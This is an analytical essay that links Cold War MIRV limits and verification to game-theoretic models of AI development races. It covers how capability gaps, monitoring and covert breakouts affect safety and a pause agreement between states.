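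The United States first tested MIRVs in August 1968, and the Soviet Union successfully tested its own in August 1973. This five-year lag in testing was as long as the freeze itself. The official history concludes that after the Soviet test there was no chance of an agreement that preserved American superiority. The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in about 1975, well before the agreement expired. The American lead had seemed adequate for the agreement's whole term but began to disappear partway through it, although the Soviet Union needed several more years to equip most of its force.

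According to the briefing notes, the United States could still add nearly 1,000 warheads by fitting MIRVs to the rest of its Minuteman missiles, and another 1,500 to 2,000 by shortening the range of its submarine missiles. These additions would raise the American total in the table to about 10,000, more than the 8,000 projected for the Soviet Union but fewer than the 12,000 that Schlesinger thought technically possible on Soviet ICBMs alone.

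A halt in testing might have weakened the American ability to respond. Moorer warned in March 1973 that the United States was liable to lose its best technical people during a moratorium. He expected a one-year moratorium to hurt the Soviet Union more, because it had more tests under way, but thought the effect would depend on the moratorium's length. A state that pauses its research may not be able to restart at the same speed, which makes the response delay harder to estimate.

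Soviet payload grew as well. According to the Department of Defense history, two of the new ICBMs, the SS-17 and SS-19, had twice the throw weight of the SS-11 they were replacing. The Interim Agreement restricted heavy missiles but did not define exactly how large a light missile could be. The United States had announced its own definition in 1972, based on the size of the SS-11, but the definition was not part of the agreement.

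In September 1974, Kissinger and Schlesinger, by then secretary of defense, drew different conclusions. Kissinger pointed out that American satellites could detect the silo modifications the Soviet Union would have to make for the SS-19. Schlesinger replied that this might help intelligence officers, but the missiles would still carry three or four times the payload. Good monitoring gave the United States warning of the change but no way to stop it.

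### Equal ceilings at Vladivostok

American negotiators kept trying to secure a lead in MIRVs by letting the Soviet Union have more launchers. In mid-1974 they proposed limiting the United States to 1,100 missiles with MIRVs and the Soviet Union to 700, but the Soviet Union refused. That August Kissinger suggested offering the Soviet Union more launchers in return for an American advantage in MIRVs. Schlesinger dismissed the idea because he thought more MIRVs were of little use if the missiles lacked the accuracy and payload to destroy silos. He wanted the talks to reduce Soviet throw weight instead.

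In October Brezhnev proposed limits of 2,400 launchers for the Soviet Union and 2,200 for the United States, counting bombers as well as missiles. The extra 200 were to offset British and French submarine missiles. Kissinger saw no military problem with this. The United States planned to have only 1,976 launchers, and he told President Gerald Ford, who had succeeded Nixon in August, that the Soviet Union could not gain a meaningful advantage from another 200. He still advised Ford to insist on equality because of the political reaction at home.

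Ford and Brezhnev agreed on equal ceilings at Vladivostok on 23 and 24 November 1974. A new treaty would allow each side 2,400 launchers, including bombers, until 1985. Up to 1,320 of these could be missiles with MIRVs. The treaty would not limit total throw weight. The equal ceilings met Jackson's demand, though the United States planned to stay 424 launchers below its ceiling.

Schlesinger, who had spent a year arguing for limits on throw weight, was fairly satisfied with the ceilings, which left the United States free to build larger missiles if it needed them. He had told Ford that autumn that American technology and bombers had offset the larger Soviet numbers in 1972, but that the situation would be different by 1985. An equal right to build gave the United States some protection against losing its technological lead, provided that Congress would pay for the weapons.

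### Counting MIRVs from outside

The Vladivostok ceiling on MIRVs required each side to know which of the other's missiles had them. Satellites could not show this for the Soviet SS-17 and SS-18, which each came in single-warhead and multiple-warhead versions. American officials worried that the Soviet Union would break out of the limit by fitting MIRVs to missiles it had declared as having single warheads. If each missile carried twelve warheads, as the CIA had projected for the largest Soviet type, 100 misdeclared missiles would add 1,100 warheads without any new silos.

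The American solution was a set of counting rules. Once a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type would count as having them. Every silo modified to take such a missile would count too. If any submarine in a class carried missiles with MIRVs, all submarines in that class would count as carrying them. Nobody had to look inside a missile to apply these rules, and a country could gain nothing by secretly adding warheads to a missile that already counted against its ceiling.

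But the rules could also count single-warhead missiles as if they carried MIRVs. The Soviet Union objected to counting its single-warhead SS-18s, and the United States offered to exempt those at separate bases if the equipment needed for MIRVs was absent. American officials also worried that they might have to count their own single-warhead Minuteman II along with the Minuteman III. The planned American force included 550 Minuteman IIIs, 496 Poseidons and 240 missiles on the new Trident submarines, for a total of 1,286, just below the limit. Adding the other 450 Minuteman missiles would have put it more than 400 over.

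Meanwhile the United States had also gained a lead in cruise missiles, which could fly low enough to evade Soviet air defences. The Soviet Union had no comparable programme. Dobrynin complained that an agreement excluding them would give the United States 11,000 "free warheads". The Defense Department resisted strict limits, as the Joint Staff later did in the START debate. Disagreements about cruise missiles and the Soviet Backfire bomber delayed the signing of SALT II until 1979.

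### Whether the lead made hidden cheating tolerable

The records clearly show that the American lead in warheads helped officials accept unequal limits. There is much less direct evidence that it made them willing to overlook more cheating. In the declassified minutes of a March 1973 discussion of the strategic balance among Nixon's advisers, no one estimates how many hidden Soviet launchers the lead could offset.

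American officials generally tried to avoid limits they could not check. The United States had wanted to ban mobile land-based missiles because satellites might miss them. Agnew said the country could not limit technology without verification, and Kissinger told reporters that any MIRV agreement would have to be verifiable by national technical means. In June 1973, Kissinger said that as far as he knew, the Soviet Union was complying with the Interim Agreement, and he promised to pursue any evidence to the contrary. Officials who relied on the warhead lead to make up for Soviet violations would have had less reason to insist on verification or to pursue evidence of cheating.

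The strongest indirect evidence is the reserve of warheads described in the briefing notes. The United States could have used it to respond to an illegal Soviet build-up as well as a legal one, but the notes discussed it only as a response to the Soviet Union adding MIRVs, which the agreement allowed and American intelligence expected.

The warhead table shows roughly how much Soviet cheating the American lead could have offset. In the second row, the Soviet Union would have had to hide about 4,900 single-warhead missiles to match the American total, far more than satellites were likely to miss. In the third row, the Soviet Union is already ahead, so there is no American lead to offset cheating. Yet no adviser at the March 1973 meeting argued that losing the MIRV lead would make a few hidden missiles decisive. They expected American submarines and bombers to survive an attack, and both sides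 still had forces large enough to retaliate. The theorists of the early 1960s had treated such forces as the main protection against cheating.

In September 1974 Schlesinger calculated that accurate Soviet warheads could destroy 900 of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Kissinger and the CIA director, William Colby, answered that submarines and bombers would still deter the attack. Schlesinger wanted the Minuteman force to survive because it could strike selected targets in a limited nuclear war. How much cheating a state can tolerate depends on what it wants its forces to do. For Schlesinger's purpose, a secret increase in Soviet warheads could matter well before it threatened America's ability to retaliate.

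Kissinger had also worried about a breakout while the United States was far ahead in MIRVs. *Nixon and Arms Control*, Garrity and Mahan's essay on Nixon's secret recordings, reports that in early 1971 Kissinger told the president that the Soviet build-up of heavy missiles pointed towards an ability to strike first, and that the United States might not be able to counter it in time. The United States was already deploying MIRVs, and the Soviet Union would not test one for another two years.

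## Race models: how the gap between developers changes risk-taking

A lead helps protect a state from cheating, and it also affects how carefully the state develops AI. A developer with a rival close behind has a reason to skip safety tests, while one far ahead has time to run them. Researchers have built simple mathematical models of this trade-off since 2013. The three main models don't include an agreement that a rival could break, so they are only indirectly relevant to tolerance of cheating. They show how safety changes when the gap shrinks, and any loss of safety is part of the harm to a state whose rival secretly catches up.

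### Skipping precautions to win

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI project succeeds with probability equal to the winner's s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that hurts everyone.

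A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capability and safety are on the same scale, so a capability gap of 1 is a lead that a rival could not overcome even by dropping all its precautions.

The teams may know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. The gap matters most directly when two teams know both capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. The second team has two options:

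- It can accept defeat. The leader succeeds with probability s, so the second team gets s(1 − e).
- It can win by taking fewer precautions. To make up for the gap, it must set its own safety just below s − Δ, and that is also its payoff.

The second team prefers to win if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can work this out too, so the most safety it can afford is

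s = Δ/e,

or full safety if the gap is larger than the enmity.

For example, if enmity is 0.8 and the gap is 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. If the leader chose 0.7 instead, the second team would get 0.14 by accepting defeat but almost 0.3 by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3. At 0.5, either option gives the second team about 0.1, so it gains nothing by cutting further. The leader wins, with a 50 percent chance of disaster.

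| Gap | Risk of disaster, enmity 0.8 | Risk of disaster, enmity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% |

In this version, the second team never wins, but the threat that it might makes the leader careless. With enmity at 0.8, a leader that is 1.0 ahead can lose 0.2 of its lead without any added risk. If a leader that is only 0.4 ahead loses the same amount, the risk rises from 50 to 75 percent. So a leader can lose some of its lead without added risk only when that lead is larger than the enmity.

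There is little reason to trust the exact numbers. In the model, disaster is certain between equally capable teams because the smallest edge in score guarantees victory, so each team keeps cutting precautions to get ahead of the other until neither takes any.

### Why more teams and more knowledge can raise the danger

When everyone knows everyone's capability, extra teams raise the risk by narrowing the leader's gap. The average gap between the top two is a third of the whole range of capabilities with two teams and a sixth with five. When nobody knows any capabilities, extra teams raise the risk because each of n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. As n grows, a team is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, but a small cut in safety still improves its chance of winning by as much as before.

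The next table applies Armstrong's formulas at the highest enmity. When the capability range is 2, a team can often make up for low capability by skipping precautions, but when the range is 10, capability mostly decides the race.

| What the teams know | Two teams, range 2 | Five teams, range 2 | Two teams, range 10 | Five teams, range 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
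| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak. But a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too, which is rare when the range of capabilities is wide and rarer still with five teams. When capabilities are public, even a very strong leader takes risks if the second team is close behind, which happens much more often than all the teams being weak.

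Armstrong and colleagues called this an information hazard, meaning that knowledge does harm. However, the effect depends on the enmity between teams. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a range of 1, the formulas give a 42 percent risk when capabilities are public and 56 percent when each team knows only its own. Leaders take more care when they can see they are well ahead, and they need a smaller lead to do so when enmity is lower.

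In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) similarly concluded that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed.

### When the better side can lose

In reality, a state that is ahead can still be unlucky. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model. Two states have capabilities, safety levels and enmity as before, but the one with the higher score has only a better chance of winning. How much better depends on what they call decisiveness, m:

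chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead in score)).

A state with a score lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 73 percent if m is 5, and 88 percent if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the higher score always wins, and the leader's safety is again Δ/e.

When decisiveness is low, cutting corners gains a state little, so both states are careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as scientists learn what a technology requires, and they give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists on all sides were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States greatly increased its spending. It later carried out the first test even though some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The example fits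 the model, but the United States also entered the war in December 1941, which could explain much of the change.

Learning a rival's capability can make the race safer or more dangerous. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut their precautions sharply when they discover they are close. With enmity at 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above that. At those settings, the added danger fades as decisiveness rises further. In the limit where the higher score always wins, Armstrong's formulas give a risk of about 49 percent whether or not the states know each other's capabilities.

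The race to build intercontinental missiles shows how ignorance can do harm. In 1957 Khrushchev declared that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles, compared with its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that honest Soviet disclosure might have prevented a dangerous race. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965 and built most of them after learning the truth, so this overestimate can explain only part of the build-up.

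They cite the first satellite as an example of the opposite case. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress and had not hurried its own programme. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, everyone could see how close the race was, and the United States launched a satellite four months later.

These results complicate the case for monitoring, because inspectors who count a rival's chips also learn how close the rival is in the race. If the gap is small and the technology is well understood, that knowledge could make both states less careful, unless an agreement gives them a better way to respond.

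In the basic version, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's carelessness matters. Their formula implies that safety can fall by 45 percent if both states' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9, and neither state knows its own capability. Each state still gives up speed for its own precautions, but the other state now gets much of the benefit. This version is closer to the case of a covert AI project, which could cause an accident while still behind.

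### Four possible worlds

Governments may not be able to adjust safety as finely as these models assume. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, gave two states a simpler choice between racing and pausing. The states are developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at almost all economically useful work. Four quantities determine what they do:

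- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage over the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. At 1, a state gains nothing from its rival's safe victory.
- The cost of losing control, C, is the harm from a disaster compared with the value of a safe win. It can be greater than 1, so a disaster can be much worse than losing to a hated rival.
- Uncertainty, σ, determines how often the weaker state wins.

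Roussel and colleagues put the chance of disaster at 15 percent if a racing state wins, based on expert surveys. In one of these, between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. There is no risk if a pausing state wins, but a state that pauses alone loses 0.15 of its capability relative to its rival. The term "pausing" is slightly misleading, because a pausing state still develops the technology, with every precaution, and can still win.

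They describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formula one of the two states always wins, so σ works as a measure of luck. A σ of 0.1 is equivalent to a decisiveness of 10 in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

An outcome is stable if neither state would gain by changing its choice alone. Depending on the four quantities, the states find themselves in one of four worlds:

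- In Safe Harmony, the only stable outcome is that both pause.
- In Preemption, the only stable outcome is that both race.
- In Trust, both outcomes are stable. Each state would pause if it were sure the other would too.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

Two thresholds separate these worlds. Let P be the leader's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. The laggard will join a pause if C is at least

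(W / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1.

The leader will pause even while the laggard races if C is at least

(0.85W / 0.15) × (exp(0.15/σ) − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

The table gives both thresholds for W = 1 and σ = 0.1, and the world that results at three different costs.

| Gap | Laggard joins a pause if C is above | Leader pauses alone if C is above | C = 2 | C = 3 | C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
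| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | Trust | Trust | Trust |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 | Preemption | Trust | Trust |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 1.4 | Subversion | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
| 0.3 | 3.9 | 0 | Subversion | Subversion | Safe Harmony |

A larger gap makes the leader more willing to pause, because it can pause and still expect to win. It makes the laggard less willing, because the laggard would probably lose a careful race and so has little to lose by racing recklessly. A joint pause therefore requires both states to fear disaster more when the gap is wide than when they are level.

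The laggard is more willing to join a pause when the stakes are smaller. At a gap of 0.2, lowering W from 1 to 0.7 reduces the cost at which it joins from 3.6 to 2.2. Doubling σ while keeping W at 1 reduces that cost to 1.6, because the laggard then has a better chance of winning a careful race and gains less by rushing.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, opinion polls, and the safety institutes that several governments have founded. This evidence suggests growing concern, but none of it measures that concern relative to the value of winning, which is the comparison the thresholds depend on.

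### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

Subversion is the world closest to tolerance, because the leader holds back even though it expects its rival to race. The next table shows what the leader loses by holding back, again with σ at 0.1. If both states race, the risk of disaster is 15 percent at every gap.

| Gap | Leader's chance of winning if both race | If only the leader pauses | Risk of disaster if only the leader pauses |
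|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 18% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 38% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 62% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 95% | 82% | 3% |

With a gap of 0.2 and a cost of 2, a leader that pauses alone gives up 26 percentage points of its chance of winning but cuts the risk of disaster by more than half. On the model's scale, where a safe win is worth 1, the leader gets 0.51 by pausing and 0.45 by racing. The laggard gets 0.21 by racing and 0.12 by pausing. Neither gains by switching when the leader pauses and the laggard races, even though the laggard is the only source of danger.

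A leader that misjudges the gap may make the wrong choice. If it believes the gap is 0.2 when the gap is 0.1, it will pause and win only 38 percent of the time. Pausing is then worth 0.19, while racing would have been worth 0.32. A leader that is 0.3 ahead can overestimate its lead by the same 0.1 and still be right to pause.

The laggard is dangerous in this model because it can win with a reckless system. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms in a situation that looks similar but is much less alarming. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the most advanced system has moved beyond it. When the danger is high enough, the leader stops at a chosen distance and waits until safety research or its rival catches up. The follower races the whole time but adds no risk while it is behind. Once the firms are level,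 both hold back unless they are already too far beyond what is safe. A leader can more easily accept a racing follower that is copying known methods than one that is trying something dangerous to overtake it.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, disputes that fear of disaster leads to restraint at all. A state that waits still suffers if its rival's system fails, so the harm from a disaster counts equally against racing and waiting, and a worse disaster would not slow the race. The disagreement depends on whether one state's restraint lowers the overall risk. In the table, a lone pause by the leader reduces that risk from 15 percent to 3 percent at the largest gap, but only to 12 percent between equals. Tan's reasoning therefore fits near-peers better than a state with a large lead.

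Researchers also disagree about whether a close race is the most dangerous kind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gain knowledge over time and decide when to use a risky technology. When the laggard catches up, the shared risk falls if enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, because the laggard no longer needs to gamble. The risk rises if enmity is moderate or the laggard is very weak. The paper compares the capable laggard to a runner who has fallen somewhat behind and can win only by cutting a corner. A leader might therefore face more danger from a hostile rival some distance behind than from an equal.

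### A race between volunteers

These models assume that states calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 volunteers online, of whom 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions after the first round.

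Each pair of players acted as two competing technology companies. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

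A winner could also suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The three groups of pairs differed only in this maximum.

The payoffs made small amounts of recklessness very attractive. In a nine-round race where the risk of a setback can reach 90 percent, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each, while two who always choose Unsafe can expect only about 7 each. But when the players are level and one always chooses Safe, the other can win the race with a single Unsafe move. That player runs a 10 percent risk of a setback and can expect about 99 units.

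After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was either 60 or 90 percent. This contradicted the researchers' prediction, made before the experiment, that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60. The 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, just enough to be statistically significant. Players' general attitude to risk, measured in a separate gamble, did not predict their choices.

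The opponent's last move mattered more. Players had about twice the odds of choosing Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, with estimates ranging from 1.8 to 2.4 times.

The effect named in the study's title is weaker and depends on what had just happened. The table uses estimates from the fullest analysis to show how a player's odds of choosing Unsafe changed with each step the player was ahead.

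| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of Unsafe per step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −26% |
| Player Safe, opponent Unsafe | −7% |
| Player Unsafe, opponent Safe | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +23% |

After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, players who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was only just significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves (p = 0.11). After players had chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimates suggest that those who were behind were less likely to choose it. In a simpler analysis that did not separate these cases, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, though not significantly.

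The experiment's design makes it hard to isolate the effect of being ahead or behind. A player can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the opponent, so reckless people tend to be in front. Fernández Domingos and Han call these findings exploratory and warn against reading them as cause and effect. They note that the race was short and that a setback hurt only the winner, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. The experiment is better evidence that people match a rival's recklessness than that falling behind makes them reckless.

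### What a model of cheating would need

The players in this experiment saw each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk after every round, which amounts to perfect monitoring with almost no detection delay. They still chose Unsafe more than half the time. They had no agreement to break, and their only way to punish an Unsafe choice was to choose Unsafe themselves.

The models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu and Roussel include no treaty, inspectors or violations. Each side chooses once, so it cannot discover what its rival has done and respond. When the models treat capabilities as public, they also rule out covert projects, because nobody can hide progress. To estimate how much cheating a state could tolerate, such a model would need an agreed limit, a way to break it secretly, a delay before detection, and a response that takes time.

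A small addition to Armstrong's two-team model accounts for hidden progress. Suppose the leader signs a promise to take every precaution and sees its rival's capability only on that day. The rival then secretly improves by an amount v, which reduces the capability gap from Δ to Δ − v. It can now win by setting its safety just below 1 − (Δ − v), while losing would give it a payoff of 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. The rival does better by winning once v exceeds Δ − e, so the leader can tolerate hidden progress only up to that amount.

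| Gap at signing | Tolerance, enmity 0.8 | Tolerance, enmity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | None | 0 |

With a gap of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, the rival would overtake a fully careful leader without cheating. With a gap of 1.0, the leader can tolerate some cheating. If a covert project gains 0.02 a month, it would use up a tolerance of 0.2 in ten months. Responding takes two months, so inspectors have eight months to find the project. But if the leader has overestimated the gap by 0.1, its tolerance is half as large and inspectors have only three months. Halving the enmity would triple the tolerance, so a leader might gain more by making defeat less harmful to its rival than by widening its lead. Tan similarly recommends promising to share the winner's gains, partly because he expects that verification could slow the research phase of a race but leave the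 final stage open to a breakout.

Other race models include a delay before a firm learns what its rival has done. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), either of two firms can stop for good, but its rival learns of this only after a random delay. If the average delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes, even though both would have stopped if they could see each other perfectly. Better monitoring can at first make an early stop less likely, because a firm that expects quick news of its rival's stop may prefer to wait for that news before stopping itself. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can hide new capabilities for a fixed period. Restraint becomes harder to sustain as that period grows, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

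Gan's model of a pause combines monitoring, breakout and a response window. An earlier paper, *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), models an agreement in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Either side can resume racing if the other cheats, and the deal can work even if neither can monitor the other perfectly. When the rewards for winning are high, though, the deal is possible only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. A leader that is very far ahead has no need to bargain.

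## A 2026 model of an AI pause: why a fixed lead buys less time each month

Gan's model of an AI pause includes secret violations, inspectors and a response, so he can calculate how quickly a lead loses its value while both states keep installing chips. A leader that could survive ten months of a rival's hidden work when it signed the agreement might not survive six months two years later.

The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. It starts when the leader has an AI that can do all the programming in AI research, and ends with an AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader gets from the first to the second in 18 months. Compute doubles every six months, which is enough to double the pace of a state's research every year. Better models also speed up research, which on the same chips runs ten times as fast at the end as at the start.

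### How a follower catches a leader that has stopped

The follower's own research adds an amount a to its capability each month. Diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap, G. Once the leader stops, the gap therefore shrinks each month by

a + δG.

If the gap was G₀ when the leader stopped, then after t months it is

G = (G₀ + a/δ) × exp(−δt) − a/δ.

Let u be the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops, or δG₀/a. The gap reaches zero when

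catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ.

The calendar lag is easier to find. A follower that was keeping pace with the leader gained a + δG₀ a month, so it was G₀/(a + δG₀) months behind. Dividing one time by the other gives

catch-up time / calendar lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u.

For the earlier follower, 12 points behind and gaining 0.4 points a month from its own research and 1.6 from diffusion, δ is 0.133 and u is 4. The catch-up time is ln 5 divided by 0.133, or 12.1 months, twice the lag. If the follower copied almost nothing, u would be close to zero and the catch-up time would nearly equal the lag.

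Gan took his starting numbers from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. The group judged that the United States was about 4 to 8 months ahead of China, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan used the ratio of the lead to the catch-up time to work out how much of China's progress must come from diffusion for both judgements to be true.

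| Calendar lag | Catch-up time | Share of the follower's progress from diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 94% |
| 6 months | 12 months | 80% |
| 8 months | 12 months | 58% |

In the full model, where research speeds up over time, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the progress of a follower with a six-month lag. Nobody has measured this share directly, and the catch-up time is sensitive to it. If the share is 61 percent, the same follower catches up in 9.1 months. A leader that knew its calendar lead exactly could therefore still overestimate its time to respond by three months.

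### Why the window shrinks while the gap stays fixed

Suppose the pause in the 12-point example has lasted a year. The gap is still 12 points, and a cheating follower would still gain 1.6 points a month from diffusion at first. But its compute has quadrupled, so its own research would now add 0.8 points a month instead of 0.4, which reduces u to 2 and the catch-up time to 8.2 months. After two years, its own research would add 1.6 points a month, u would be 1, and the catch-up time would be 5.2 months.

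Gan's full model gives similar catch-up times: 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.61 after a year and 5.74 after two. If the pause went on indefinitely, the catch-up time would approach zero. Inspectors who compared only the two states' best models would not detect this decline, because the gap between those models would stay the same.

A fixed detection standard can therefore become inadequate during an agreement. Suppose a two-year pause requires inspectors to find any covert project within a year, which is roughly how long a follower that cheated from the start would need to catch up. The follower begins cheating in month 12, and inspectors discover the project in month 22. They have met the standard, but the follower passed the leader more than a month before the discovery.

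Compute may be growing somewhat more slowly than Gan assumes. In Gan's model it doubles every six months, so it quadruples every year. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, a report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's own computing power grew about fourfold. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. If compute tripled every year in the 12-point example, the catch-up time would still shrink, but a little more slowly, to 9.0 months after a year and 6.4 after two.

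The follower's growth matters most here, and Gan assumes it equals the leader's. China may not be able to match American growth using only its own factories. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips.

Gan does not account for how a pause could change the number of chips companies buy. Companies would still have some reason to buy chips, because they could earn money by serving customers with existing models. The AI Futures Project calls the compute left unused for research under an agreement "dry tinder", because it could allow a very fast advance once the agreement ended.

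### What each state gains from the agreement

Gan assigns payoffs to four outcomes to find out whether two states would accept a pause and keep to it. Each state values survival at 1 and strategic control of the technology at another 4. If both pause or both race, each expects half the control. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if only one pauses and 40 percent if neither does. Developing the technology lowers a state's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

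| Outcome for a state | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout: it advances while its rival waits | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Cooperation: both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Race: both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting: its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both states prefer cooperation to a race. But without monitoring, each does better by advancing whatever the other does, so they race.

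An agreement adds three steps. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, which is the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a continuing violation. If the follower accepts, each state pays 27 × m. Each then decides whether to pause or to advance secretly. A discovery is equally likely at any moment, so the chance of at least one within a response window of w months is

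1 − exp(−mw).

If the wronged state discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its research and both states receive the race payoff of 1.0. Restarting is credible because 1.0 is better than the 0.6 it would get from waiting. If it discovers the cheating too late, the cheater keeps the breakout payoff of 3.2.

Monitoring must be strong enough to deter cheating. The cheater's average payoff must not exceed the 2.5 it would get by complying, which requires

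m ≥ ln[(breakout − race) / (cooperation − race)] / w = ln(2.2/1.5) / w = 0.383 / w.

It must also be cheap enough for both states to accept. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither state will pay more than that for monitoring:

m ≤ 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556.

At that maximum, inspectors would take 18 months on average to discover a violation. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The next table shows a planned 36-month pause, assuming that the wronged state can restart as soon as it learns of a violation.

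| Month of the pause | Response window, months | Average time to a discovery needed for deterrence, months | Payoff from cooperation after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | 0.70 |

The window reaches 6.89 months in month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter a breakout would leave both states worse off than a race would, so they would not agree to it. At month 24 inspectors could still deter cheating, but the payoff from a monitored pause would be 0.70, compared with 1.0 from a race. Even before month 18.9 cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because if each state expects the other to race, both will.

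### Deterring a breakout and surviving one

The monitoring in the table makes cheating unattractive, even though an attempt would probably succeed. At the start of the pause, inspectors need an average of 31 months to discover a project that can overtake the leader in 12 months. They have a 32 percent chance of finding it in time, so 68 percent of attempted breakouts succeed.

This is enough to deter a follower with Gan's payoffs. The follower gains only 0.7 over cooperation if its breakout succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is discovered. But the leader has to judge those payoffs correctly. If the follower values control at 5 instead of 4, deterring it requires a 39 percent chance of timely discovery. A treaty designed for the lower value would fail to deter the follower, and the breakout would probably succeed.

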